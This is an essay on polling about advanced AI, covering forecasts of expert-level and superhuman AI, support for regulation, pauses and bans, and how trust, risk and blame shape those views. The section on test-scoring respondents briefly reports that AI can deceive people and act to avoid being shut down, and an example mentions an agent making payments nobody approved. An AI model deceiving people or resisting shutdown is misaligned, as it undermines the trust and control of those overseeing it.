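|---|---|---|
| Developers will build it | 75% | 67% |
| Something will prevent it | 15% | 23% |
| Not sure whether it will be built | 10% | 11% |
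| Nobody should ever build it | 17% | 30% |
| Nobody should build it until it is shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | About 34% |

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 73% of respondents supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI, while 12% opposed strong regulation. It also found that 64% supported an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe.

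Neither publication gives the policy views of those who expected AI to arrive, but the totals set a minimum. If 75% expected expert-level AI and 73% wanted heavy regulation, at least 48% held both views. So at least 64% of the people who expected expert-level AI wanted heavy regulation, and by the same arithmetic at least about half of them wanted a pause. Among those who expected superhuman AI, the minimums are 60% for heavy regulation and 46% for a pause.

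These figures rule out the idea that people who expect advanced AI generally stop wanting to control it. A smaller but still substantial effect is possible. For example, support for heavy regulation could be 64% among people who expect expert-level AI and 100% among everyone else.

The totals also don't show whether people who wanted a ban expected superhuman AI to be built anyway. Only 30% wanted nobody ever to build it, while 34% either thought something would prevent it or weren't sure. In principle, everyone who wanted a ban could have been in that 34%.

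### A forecast is not a belief in inevitability

The survey asked people for a forecast, and people can expect something to happen without believing it is inevitable. A woman whose neighbour drives home drunk every Friday expects him to do it again this week, but she may still call the police because she thinks he can be stopped.

About half of respondents expected expert-level AI to arrive with minimal safeguards. Some may have thought that nothing could stop it, and others that Congress could but wouldn't. Only the first belief is a reason to give up on Congress.

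The group who expected something to prevent AI is just as mixed, because it includes both people who thought the technology would fail and people who thought government would step in. Some people may also have answered without much thought. Bryson Gillette found that 23% gave an answer implying that something would prevent superhuman AI, but very few chose "never" when another question asked for a date. Some of that 23% must have given a date anyway or said they weren't sure.

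### What respondents read first

Before answering, respondents read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were "actively working" on expert-level AI, and that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks. These descriptions gave people who had never thought about the subject a good reason to predict that such AI would be developed, so the 75% and 67% are probably higher than they would have been otherwise.

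The descriptions may also have raised support for regulation. Respondents rated a list of risks, including human extinction, as reasons not to develop AI. The questionnaire was balanced, since they also rated a similar number of benefits, such as curing diseases. But people who have just thought about human extinction may support safety rules more than they otherwise would.

The Future of Life Institute has an interest in the result, which it calls "a clear mandate" for policymakers. If a more neutral survey had found 60% support for heavy regulation instead of 73%, the totals would guarantee that at least 47% of people who expected expert-level AI supported heavy regulation, rather than at least 64%. The totals alone would then no longer show that most of that group wanted it.

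Respondents also rated each policy separately, so they could support policies that conflict. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavy regulation was the most popular approach, so at least a few must have supported both. The 64% who supported a pause may also include people who would have chosen slower development if they had been allowed only one option, as respondents in some other polls were.

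### The best informed expect it most

Bryson Gillette also tested respondents on what AI can already do and sorted them by their scores out of 16. The highest scorers were the most likely to expect advanced AI and the most cautious about building it.

| Opinion | High scorers (24% of sample) | Moderate scorers (61%) | Low scorers (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will build expert-level AI | 86% | 74% | 59% |
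| Developers will build superhuman AI | 77% | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody should build superhuman AI, at least until it is shown to be safe | 72% | 64% | 49% |

Bryson Gillette writes that support for stronger regulation also rises with knowledge but gives no percentages, so the last row is the nearest available measure. The equivalent figures for expert-level AI are 71%, 58% and 45%. The 71% is probably a mistake, because the published shares of high scorers who were opposed, ambivalent and in favour add up to 109%. A figure of 62% would fix that and would also match the total for the whole sample. The figures would still rise with knowledge, but the gap between high and moderate scorers would shrink from 13 points to 4.

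The high scorers were the most interested in controlling AI, which is not what one would expect if believing that AI is coming made people think control was pointless. This counts against any simple version of the effect but doesn't rule the effect out, because a comparison between groups can hide the opposite pattern within each group. The following breakdown is invented, but its totals match the real ones for superhuman AI.

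| Share who want superhuman AI stopped or delayed | Out of 100 high scorers | Out of 100 low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Among those who expect it | 52 of 77 (68%) | 22 of 54 (41%) |
| Among those who don't expect it or aren't sure | 20 of 23 (87%) | 27 of 46 (59%) |
| Everyone | 72 of 100 | 49 of 100 |

In this example, people who expect superhuman AI are nearly 20 points less likely to want it stopped or delayed, whatever their score. The high scorers are still more cautious overall, for some reason other than their forecast.

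That something could be awareness of danger, which the test partly measures. Respondents got a point for knowing that AI can already deceive people, and another for knowing that it can act to avoid being shut down. Fewer than half got either one right. Someone who knows both facts has good reason to want strict rules.

The test may also partly measure attention. Low scorers had weaker opinions about nearly everything, including the benefits. Among them, 68% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 91% of high scorers, and 48% considered extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 79% of high scorers. People who click through an online survey without reading it tend to do badly on the test, and their careless answers also dilute support for whatever most people favour. That alone could make expecting AI and wanting to regulate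 it appear correlated.

People who *said* they knew a lot about AI differed from those who did well on the test. Among those claiming advanced or expert knowledge, 71% expected expert-level AI, slightly below the average, and 46% supported unrestricted development. They were less sure that AI was coming and more relaxed about it, which again is not what the "why bother?" theory predicts. But this group includes many enthusiasts, who might be less sure because they worry that governments will block it.

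The one hint in the other direction is that a pause was among the three most popular approaches for low scorers but not for high scorers, who preferred rules like those for medicines or software. A pause was also in the top three for households earning under $50,000, of whom 67% expected expert-level AI, but not for those earning over $100,000, of whom 82% did. Perhaps people who are surer that AI is coming see a pause as unrealistic and turn to regulation instead. But these are rankings within each group, so high scorers may have supported a pause as much as low scorers did while liking other policies more.

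### Wanting control without having it

Most Americans have told the Pew Research Center that they feel they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. Kennedy and colleagues found in June 2025 that most also wanted more control, which suggests that feeling powerless had not made them stop caring. The increase since 2024 in the share wanting more control came mostly from people who had previously been unsure, because the share who were comfortable with the control they had fell only from 19% to 17%.

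The same survey has another example of people wanting something they doubt they can have. It found that 76% thought it very or extremely important to be able to tell whether a picture, video or text came from AI, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could. At least 29% must have held both views.

Many people want control over AI so that they can use it on their own terms. In Pew's survey, 73% were willing to let it help with daily tasks at least a little. This kind of control is separate from stopping superhuman AI, because a person can refuse to use a chatbot without influencing what OpenAI builds next.

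*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively in February 2026, up from 62% in 2024. If the same people had answered both this survey and the Future of Life Institute's, at least 40% would have wanted heavy regulation while doubting that the government could regulate effectively.

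That doubt depends a lot on who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats without confidence rose by 20 points to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. People who thought AI was beyond anyone's control would have no reason to change their minds after an election, so much of this pessimism is probably about politicians rather than the technology.

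### Job fears and political engagement

Beliefs about AI might also affect whether people take part in politics. In focus groups described by the Foundation for American Innovation, young Americans worried that AI was moving power from workers to their employers. Someone who believes this could join a union or a campaign, or could stay out of politics because they think employers have already won.

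Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, found signs of the second reaction. They used survey data from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Respondents tended to see AI as replacing jobs rather than creating them, and those who did were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in politics, social background and attitudes to technology.

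A survey can't show whether pessimism about AI or dissatisfaction with politics came first, since people who are already dissatisfied may expect the worst of AI. So Granulo and colleagues ran two experiments, one with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and one with 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read that AI would replace jobs and others that it would create them. Those who read about lost jobs reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with the future of AI.

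The effect is the difference between a gloomy message and a hopeful one, so the gloomy message may have discouraged people or the hopeful one may have encouraged them. The experiments also measured what people said, minutes after reading, they were willing to do, not whether they later wrote to anyone or voted differently.

AlphaGalileo's press release *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* notes that the study did not look at psychological mechanisms, so it doesn't show that people withdrew because they felt powerless. They could have been angry at politicians for letting AI take jobs. In LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy*, Granulo suggests that people's beliefs might change if they heard that AI's future "is not predetermined". This is reasonable, but the experiments only varied what people read about jobs, so they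 didn't test whether hearing that the outcome could still be changed makes a difference.

People can also withdraw from politics without giving up on policy. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents thought AI would substitute for workers' skills, reduce jobs and wages, and benefit only firms. They tended to favour taxing and regulating AI to slow its adoption. The two studies suggest that people who fear for their jobs may want the government to act but be less willing to take part in politics themselves. This is closer to powerlessness than to fatalism, but it could still weaken regulation because politicians hear more from people who participate.

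### The experiment nobody seems to have run

There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers told some people that advanced AI was inevitable, told others that it wasn't, and compared their support for regulation or a pause. Without one, nobody can say how much believing that advanced AI is inevitable changes that support.

Such an experiment could well find an effect, since short messages can change opinions on AI policy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed messages about AI's environmental effects to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidising AI adoption. But those messages changed how good or bad AI seemed, which a message about inevitability would have to avoid doing.

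It is hard to test whether believing that AI is inevitable makes people less likely to want a pause. The most natural way to tell people it is inevitable is to say that China will build it if America doesn't, but that also gives them a rival to fear. They might then reject a pause because they want to win the race, even if they think a pause would work. A cleaner test could tell some participants that governments have held back other technologies, such as human cloning, and tell others that such efforts usually fail. It would then have to ask separately whether there *should* be a pause and whether one *could* work. If the message changed only the second answer, people would have become more pessimistic without wanting a pause any less.

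### When senators call AI unstoppable

People with power over AI have already used the claim that it can't be stopped as an argument against trying to stop it. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Over about 15 hours, 21 people testified, many of them from technology companies. One of the three main themes Leach found in their statements was that AI is inevitable.

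William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that "The AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone can copy published algorithms anywhere in the world. Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at an earlier hearing. Sam Altman of OpenAI never called AI inevitable, but Leach argues that he assumed it was. Altman contrasted releasing AI gradually, so that society could adjust, with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once, and did not include the option of not building it.

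Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, is the clearest case. He said of the experts' call for a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared AI to a gold rush, with everybody after the gold and hardly anyone enforcing the law. Leach concludes that because Blumenthal believed AI was inevitable, he thought legislation to slow or meaningfully shape it would not happen.

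Blumenthal's words rule out a pause, but his complaint about a lack of law enforcers sounds like a case for hiring some, and one of the hearings he chaired was about how to legislate on AI. The reason he gave was a gold rush, not the nature of technology. A gold rush happens because people want gold and nobody stops them, and a legislature can do something about the lack of restraint. Like many members of the public, he may have thought a pause would not happen and still favoured rules.

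Leach makes a stronger point about the industry witnesses, who described AI as impossible to stop but also as so delicate that anything beyond light regulation might hold it back. Both can't be true of the same thing. The best defence is that AI in general may be unstoppable, while America's lead in it is easy to lose. Dally did talk about preserving that lead. But the argument then depends on what other countries would do, which an agreement with them might change.

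The analysis is limited evidence of how common this talk was. Leach doesn't count the witnesses who called AI inevitable, chose the quotations to illustrate themes, and is openly critical of the industry. At least two witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the senators heard from people who thought a pause was possible.

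A voter who says that a pause won't happen is guessing what other people will do, whereas the chair of the subcommittee is partly predicting what he and his colleagues will do, and by saying it he may help make it true. Some of the Americans who expect advanced AI to arrive with minimal safeguards may have got that view from him.

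## How fear, blame and trust relate to support for regulation, pauses and bans

People who tell a pollster that they want AI regulated can mean very different things. In the bakery case, company liability could make the accounting-software company pay the late-tax penalty. Before the company rented the agent to anyone, a safety rule could have made it require human approval for every payment. Slowing AI development, pausing it until developers show that new systems are safe, or banning superhuman AI would not have helped the bakery, because the agent already existed. These three policies mostly deal with systems that nobody has built yet, so someone can want companies to pay for today's harm and still oppose all three.

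### How support falls from rules to bans

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% of US adults think AI should be strictly regulated because of its potential risks, while 25% prefer minimal regulation to promote innovation. The researchers surveyed 5,154 people online between 5 July and 1 August 2026.

Polls from the following autumn covered stronger measures. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), more than two-thirds of voters backed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence. The figure covers both measures, so it doesn't show how many voters would back the ban alone. In late October, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters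 opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Some of them may disapprove without wanting a law against it.

| Policy | What the question offered | Support | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company liability | Any number of remedies from a list | 64% | YouGov, Britain, August 2026 |
| Safety rules | Independent standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 |
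| Strict regulation | A choice between strict and minimal regulation | 59% | Rutgers, July 2026 |
| Slower development | One of four options | 47% | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 |
| Conditional pause | One of four options | 30% | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 |
| Conditional pause | Several policies, each with its own rating | 64% | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 |
| Pause and ban together | A bill in Congress | 68% | Common Dreams, September 2026 |
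| Permanent ban on superhuman AI | One of several views on when to build it | 30% | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 |

The two figures for a conditional pause are 34 points apart, the same as the gap between support for a pause and support for a permanent ban in the Future of Life Institute's survey. The format of a question can therefore affect the level of support as much as the policy it describes.

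Comparing support for policies within one poll is safer than comparing across polls. In Quinnipiac University's poll, support was far lower for stopping development than for safety standards, and CBS News also found that the public wanted to slow AI but not stop it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, support fell only from 73% for heavy regulation to 64% for a pause, but was less than half as high for a permanent ban as for a pause.

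The two polls probably differ on the pause because only Quinnipiac made people choose between stopping and slowing down. Most Americans seem willing to accept slower progress for safety. Majority support for a complete stop depends on whether the pollster also offers a milder option.

### Similar wishes, different verdicts on the government

In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. A majority of Republicans wanted strict regulation even though a majority also had confidence in AI.

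A different question produced a much wider gap. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 US adults each, one in February and March and the other in June and July. Respondents in both said whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and whether they would support new data centers in their area.

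| | Government has done too little: Feb–Mar | Government has done too little: Jun–Jul | Oppose local data centers: Feb–Mar | Oppose local data centers: Jun–Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 65% | 68% | 49% | 61% |
| Democrats | 77% | 80% | 57% | 69% |
| Independents | 61% | 61% | 51% | 53% |
| Republicans | 53% | 58% | 39% | 54% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 22 points in Annenberg's summer survey, compared with five in the Rutgers survey. The most likely reason is that Annenberg asked people to judge what "the government" had done, which in 2026 meant a Republican administration, while Rutgers asked only what the rules should be. Republicans may want strict rules about as much as Democrats do but be more inclined to think their own side has done enough. Part of the difference could also come from who answered, because Annenberg used a panel built on random sampling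 and Rutgers used an online sample with quotas for age, sex, race and region.

The three-point rise in the share who said "too little" could easily be due to chance. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of the same people both times, and even among them the change was not statistically significant. Both surveys ended before the warnings of September 2026, so they can't show whether those warnings increased demand for regulation.

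Opposition to data centers, however, rose by 12 points in four months, far more than chance would explain. Over the same period, the share of people expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country did not rise. It was 42% in the first survey and 39% in the second. Opposition to one part of the AI industry can therefore grow quickly without any growth in fear. Some opponents may fear superintelligence, but many may not want a large industrial building nearby or may be thinking of their electricity bills, since 38% expected AI to affect household utility costs for the worse.

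In Annenberg's first survey, 52% of Americans wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% preferred the states, and a third weren't sure.

### People wanted a pause before they were very worried

Pollsters first asked about a pause in the spring of 2023, after the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for one. Depending on the wording, 58–61% of Americans told YouGov they supported it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put a more neutral question to 2,444 US adults that April. It told respondents only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, and it included the views of others who disagreed. Support was 51%, with 25% opposed. Including the opposing view can't fully explain the lower support, because 60% were in favour in a YouGov version that also included one.

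These polls are too old to show what people want now, but Rethink Priorities also measured worry in the same people. It estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. If 51% supported a pause, at least 23% of adults, or nearly half of the pause's supporters, must have supported it despite worrying little or not at all. Only 22% of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, so most supporters of a pause did not think so.

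Some people may have supported a pause as a precaution, without being very worried about AI. Support was still higher among people who worried more, expected more harm or thought extinction more likely. Worry and beliefs about extinction had weaker and less certain links to support for a federal agency that would regulate AI roughly as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. About 70% supported such an agency, including many who can't have been very frightened.

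### Perceived risk and trust

The most detailed analysis of what predicts support is *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). It draws on the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which 1,099 US adults answered between May and July 2023, and uses two measures of policy support. One averages responses to three statements about slowing AI development through public campaigns or regulation. The other averages support for bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centers large enough to train it, and on sentient AI.

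Among respondents who rated each policy separately, average support was 4.8 for slowing down and 4.7 for bans, both on scales from 1 to 7.

The researchers then fitted three statistical models, each adding variables to the one before. The first used only characteristics such as age, sex, income, politics and exposure to AI, and it explained just 8% of the variation in support for slowing down and 6% for bans. The second added trust in government, AI companies and AI systems. The third added perceived risk, averaged across four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations.

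| | Slowing down: trust model | Slowing down: full model | Bans: trust model | Bans: full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |
| Variation explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

The coefficients are in standard deviations. With everything else in the full model held equal, the model predicts that a person who sees one standard deviation more risk (about 1.6 points on the seven-point scale) will support bans by 0.59 standard deviations more, or almost one point out of seven. For slowing down, the difference is about three-quarters of a point. Perceived risk is the strongest predictor of both.

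Trust in companies no longer predicts opposition to bans once the statistical model includes perceived risk. People who trust AI companies may oppose bans mainly because they see less danger. But they are somewhat less supportive of slowing AI down than others who see as much danger.

Bullock and colleagues write that people with more trust in government favour regulation, but this holds only when comparing people who have the same level of trust in AI companies and AI systems. Without accounting for those other kinds of trust, people who trusted governments more were less likely to support slowing AI down, with a correlation of −0.28. People who trust governments also tend to trust AI companies and AI systems.

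Even that link may not be entirely about trust. Two of the three questions behind the government measure ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When the researchers used only the question about trust, the coefficient for slowing down fell from 0.23 to 0.09 in the trust model. So believing that governments *can* control AI seems to go with wanting them to, at least slightly. This is a small piece of evidence on fatalism, the idea that people give up on rules they think can't work.

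People can also distrust their government and still want it to do more. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites British surveys from 2023 in which 60% thought their government was doing too little to regulate AI, while 68% had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI effectively.

No AIMS coefficient isolates the fear of losing control, because that fear is split between two predictors. The risk measure covers harm of any kind, so a respondent worried about her job or privacy could score highly on it. The measure of trust in companies, rather than the risk measure, includes a question about whether developers can control all current and future versions of their AI.

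The strong link between perceived risk and support for bans may also be somewhat inflated. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and agreeing with any of the four statements about risk or the three about bans counted as being against AI. The measure of support for slowing AI down included one statement worded the other way round, and its link with perceived risk was weaker. Because everyone answered only once, the researchers could not test what causes what. Perceived danger may lead people to want a ban, but people who already dislike AI may also be more likely to see it as dangerous.

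### Whether lax rules cause fear or fear makes rules look lax

In June 2023, the polling company FORSA asked more directly about losing control in a German telephone survey of 1,506 people aged 14 and over, conducted for the German government. About 40% strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, and another 30% somewhat agreed.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed the answers with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each survey question is a point and arrows connect questions whose answers help to predict one another. Each point has a table of probabilities. The researchers used software to find the set of arrows that best fitted the data without needless complexity, and repeated the search on 2,000 random resamples of the data to see which arrows kept appearing. They could then enter an answer to one question and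 see how the probabilities for the others changed.

Fear that AI will become uncontrollable was directly connected to people's views of the European Union's planned AI regulation. The probability of strong fear was 59.8% among people who thought the regulation wasn't strict enough and 28.7% among those who thought it was appropriate.

It is tempting to conclude that lax regulation frightens people, but the same figures fit the opposite story. This is what the network's probabilities would mean for 1,000 Germans:

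| | Regulation not strict enough | Any other view | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly fear uncontrollable AI | 190 | 208 | 398 |
| Do not strongly fear it | 128 | 474 | 602 |
| Total | 318 | 682 | 1,000 |

The 190 people in the top left corner have strong fear and find the regulation too lax. They make up about 60% of those who find the regulation too lax and about 48% of those with strong fear. Because both percentages describe the same 190 people, neither shows whether weak rules cause fear or fear makes rules look weak.

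The arrow from fear to the view of the regulation in the published network doesn't establish that fear causes that view either. Arrows in a Bayesian network show the direction of the calculation, and with data from a single survey, a network with some arrows reversed can often fit equally well. Cremaschi and colleagues also ruled out in advance some arrows that seemed implausible, such as any from opinions about AI to a person's age. They acknowledge that their data limit what they can conclude about causes.

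A general dislike of AI might also explain both opinions, by making people more fearful and harder to satisfy with any set of rules. Among people who strongly disagreed that AI would make everyday life easier, 64% strongly feared it would become uncontrollable, compared with 23% of those who strongly agreed. That gap is wider than the one for views on regulation. Since 77% hadn't heard of the EU regulation, many of them were probably giving a first impression of it, which a general dislike of AI could easily influence.

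Fear had little to do with whether Germans wanted any legal requirements for AI at all. About 90% did, including 73% of those who thought the EU regulation too strict. Calculated from the network's tables, support was roughly 91% among people with strong fear of uncontrollable AI and 88% among those who strongly disagreed that they feared it. With support this high, fear can't make much difference. It could make more difference to how strict people want the rules to be, which may be why perceived risk mattered so much for support for the bans in the AIMS survey.

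### From blame to policy

Psychologists have found that beliefs about what causes a problem lead to policy preferences less reliably than one might expect. So someone who blames the company for a harm may not support making companies pay, and someone who blames careless users may not support rules on how people use AI. *When and Why Beliefs About the Causes of a Policy Problem* (2026), in the *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, tries to explain why earlier studies contradicted one another. Its preprint, *When and why causal beliefs predict policy support*, describes six studies with 10,728 people.

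People's beliefs about what causes a problem predict their support for a policy only when those beliefs are specific and match what the policy does. Telling people about a specific, matching cause could also increase their support, apparently because it made the policy look more likely to work. General beliefs and beliefs about other causes had no such effect.

If the same is true of AI, the belief that AI companies are to blame is too general to predict much about which laws people want. The bakery's owner might believe that the software company left payments switched on by default because it had nothing to lose. She would then have reason to want a liability rule, which would give it something to lose. If she still blamed the company but thought it had never imagined the agent would make payments, she would have more reason to want mandatory testing. If she blamed the bookkeeper for not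 reading the manual, she might favour compulsory training for people who use agents at work.

This theory fits liability less well than safety rules, because people can want wrongdoers held liable whether or not that prevents future harm. The studies were also about causes rather than blame.

There is little direct evidence on how blame for AI harm relates to support for remedies. YouGov asked Britons who was most responsible for the AI incidents of summer 2026 and which remedies they supported, but published only the totals for each question. Since 56% named the company and 64% supported liability, at least 20% did both. The totals don't show whether the two answers are related, because support for liability could be the same 64% among people who blamed the company and among everyone else. YouGov could show whether they are by publishing the answers to one question broken down by the other.

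Most people who worry more about human misuse of AI than about AI acting alone still seem to want rules for the companies that make it. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents doing harm by themselves, and 86% of all respondents favoured independent safety standards for developers. Even if everyone who didn't favour the standards was among that 52%, about 73% of the group would still have supported them. They may reason that a company can make its product harder to misuse, as manufacturers do with childproof medicine bottles.

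Rules on the use of AI are also popular, at least when they apply to organisations. In the Rutgers survey, 76% thought employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants, and fewer than 6% disagreed. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. These results fit the idea that people support rules for those they blame, because employers, banks and courts are deployers, and YouGov's chatbot survey found that people readily blame deployers. The results don't test that idea, because Rutgers didn't ask about blame, and they don't show whether people support rules for individuals such as the bookkeeper.

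Research on jobs provides the clearest sign that people support policies that match their specific beliefs. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports that people who expected AI to replace workers tended to favour slowing its adoption. Dreksler and colleagues describe a study of 24 countries in which people who worried about automation were more supportive of compensation, such as unemployment benefits, but not of education and retraining.

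### Which warnings might make people act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners who want limits on the most dangerous AI should mostly avoid talking about extinction. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

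Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the person picked the most and the least persuasive. This method prevents people from rating every message as very persuasive. On average, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups. It ranked highest among 18–24-year-olds, where it came fourth.

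This ranking doesn't show how persuasive any of the messages was. The message about extinction might still move thousands of people to sign a petition, even though it came last. The focus groups give some reason to suspect that the winning message, about jobs, might move hardly anyone, because people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

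Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaign could say on a theme. One message on mental health, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. Better-written messages on existential risk might have been more persuasive too. The fieldwork took place almost a year before AI company staff and executives began to warn the public in September 2026, and a warning from inside the industry may be more persuasive than a campaigner's slogan.

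Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and their difficulty relating to dangers they have never experienced. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI. The explanations may be unnecessary, since people could simply think that extinction is unlikely and job losses are likely.

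They recommend building support around jobs and children, then turning it into support for measures that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety testing before release, independent audits and liability. They admit that this could stall at shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots. The research on causal beliefs makes that outcome look fairly likely. A parent who worries about her son's attachment to a chatbot has a specific reason to want an age limit, but a campaign would have to give her a separate reason to want a pause on superhuman AI. Safety testing is the most promising common ground, because it could plausibly protect her son and everybody else.

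### What support costs the respondent

Survey respondents can support a pause without giving anything up. They don't have to stop using a chatbot, accept a smaller pension because technology shares have fallen, or vote against a candidate they otherwise like. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards does mention a drawback, slower development, but most people would hardly notice it in their own lives.

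Voters don't rank AI highly when they have to choose between issues. In the early summer of 2026, only 6% of registered voters told *The Argument* that AI was one of their top two issues. A year earlier, the Seismic Foundation, where two of the message test's researchers work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered the use of AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Both surveys predate the warnings of September 2026, so AI may rank higher now.

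A low ranking doesn't make people's answers insincere. If respondents were making up their opinions on the spot, they would often give a different answer the next time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed most of the same people twice, about four months apart, and their expectations of AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64 between the two interviews. Random answers would give a correlation of about zero. Opinions about local data centers were nearly as stable, at 0.55, even though many people had turned against them in the meantime. Annenberg didn't publish this correlation for views on regulation.

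The low ranking matters more for what governments will do. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that when the public pays little attention to an issue, political elites and institutions largely determine policy, whatever the majority prefers. If hardly any of the 86% who want safety standards vote on the issue, a legislator who ignores them loses few votes and may gain campaign money from an industry that cares a great deal about it.
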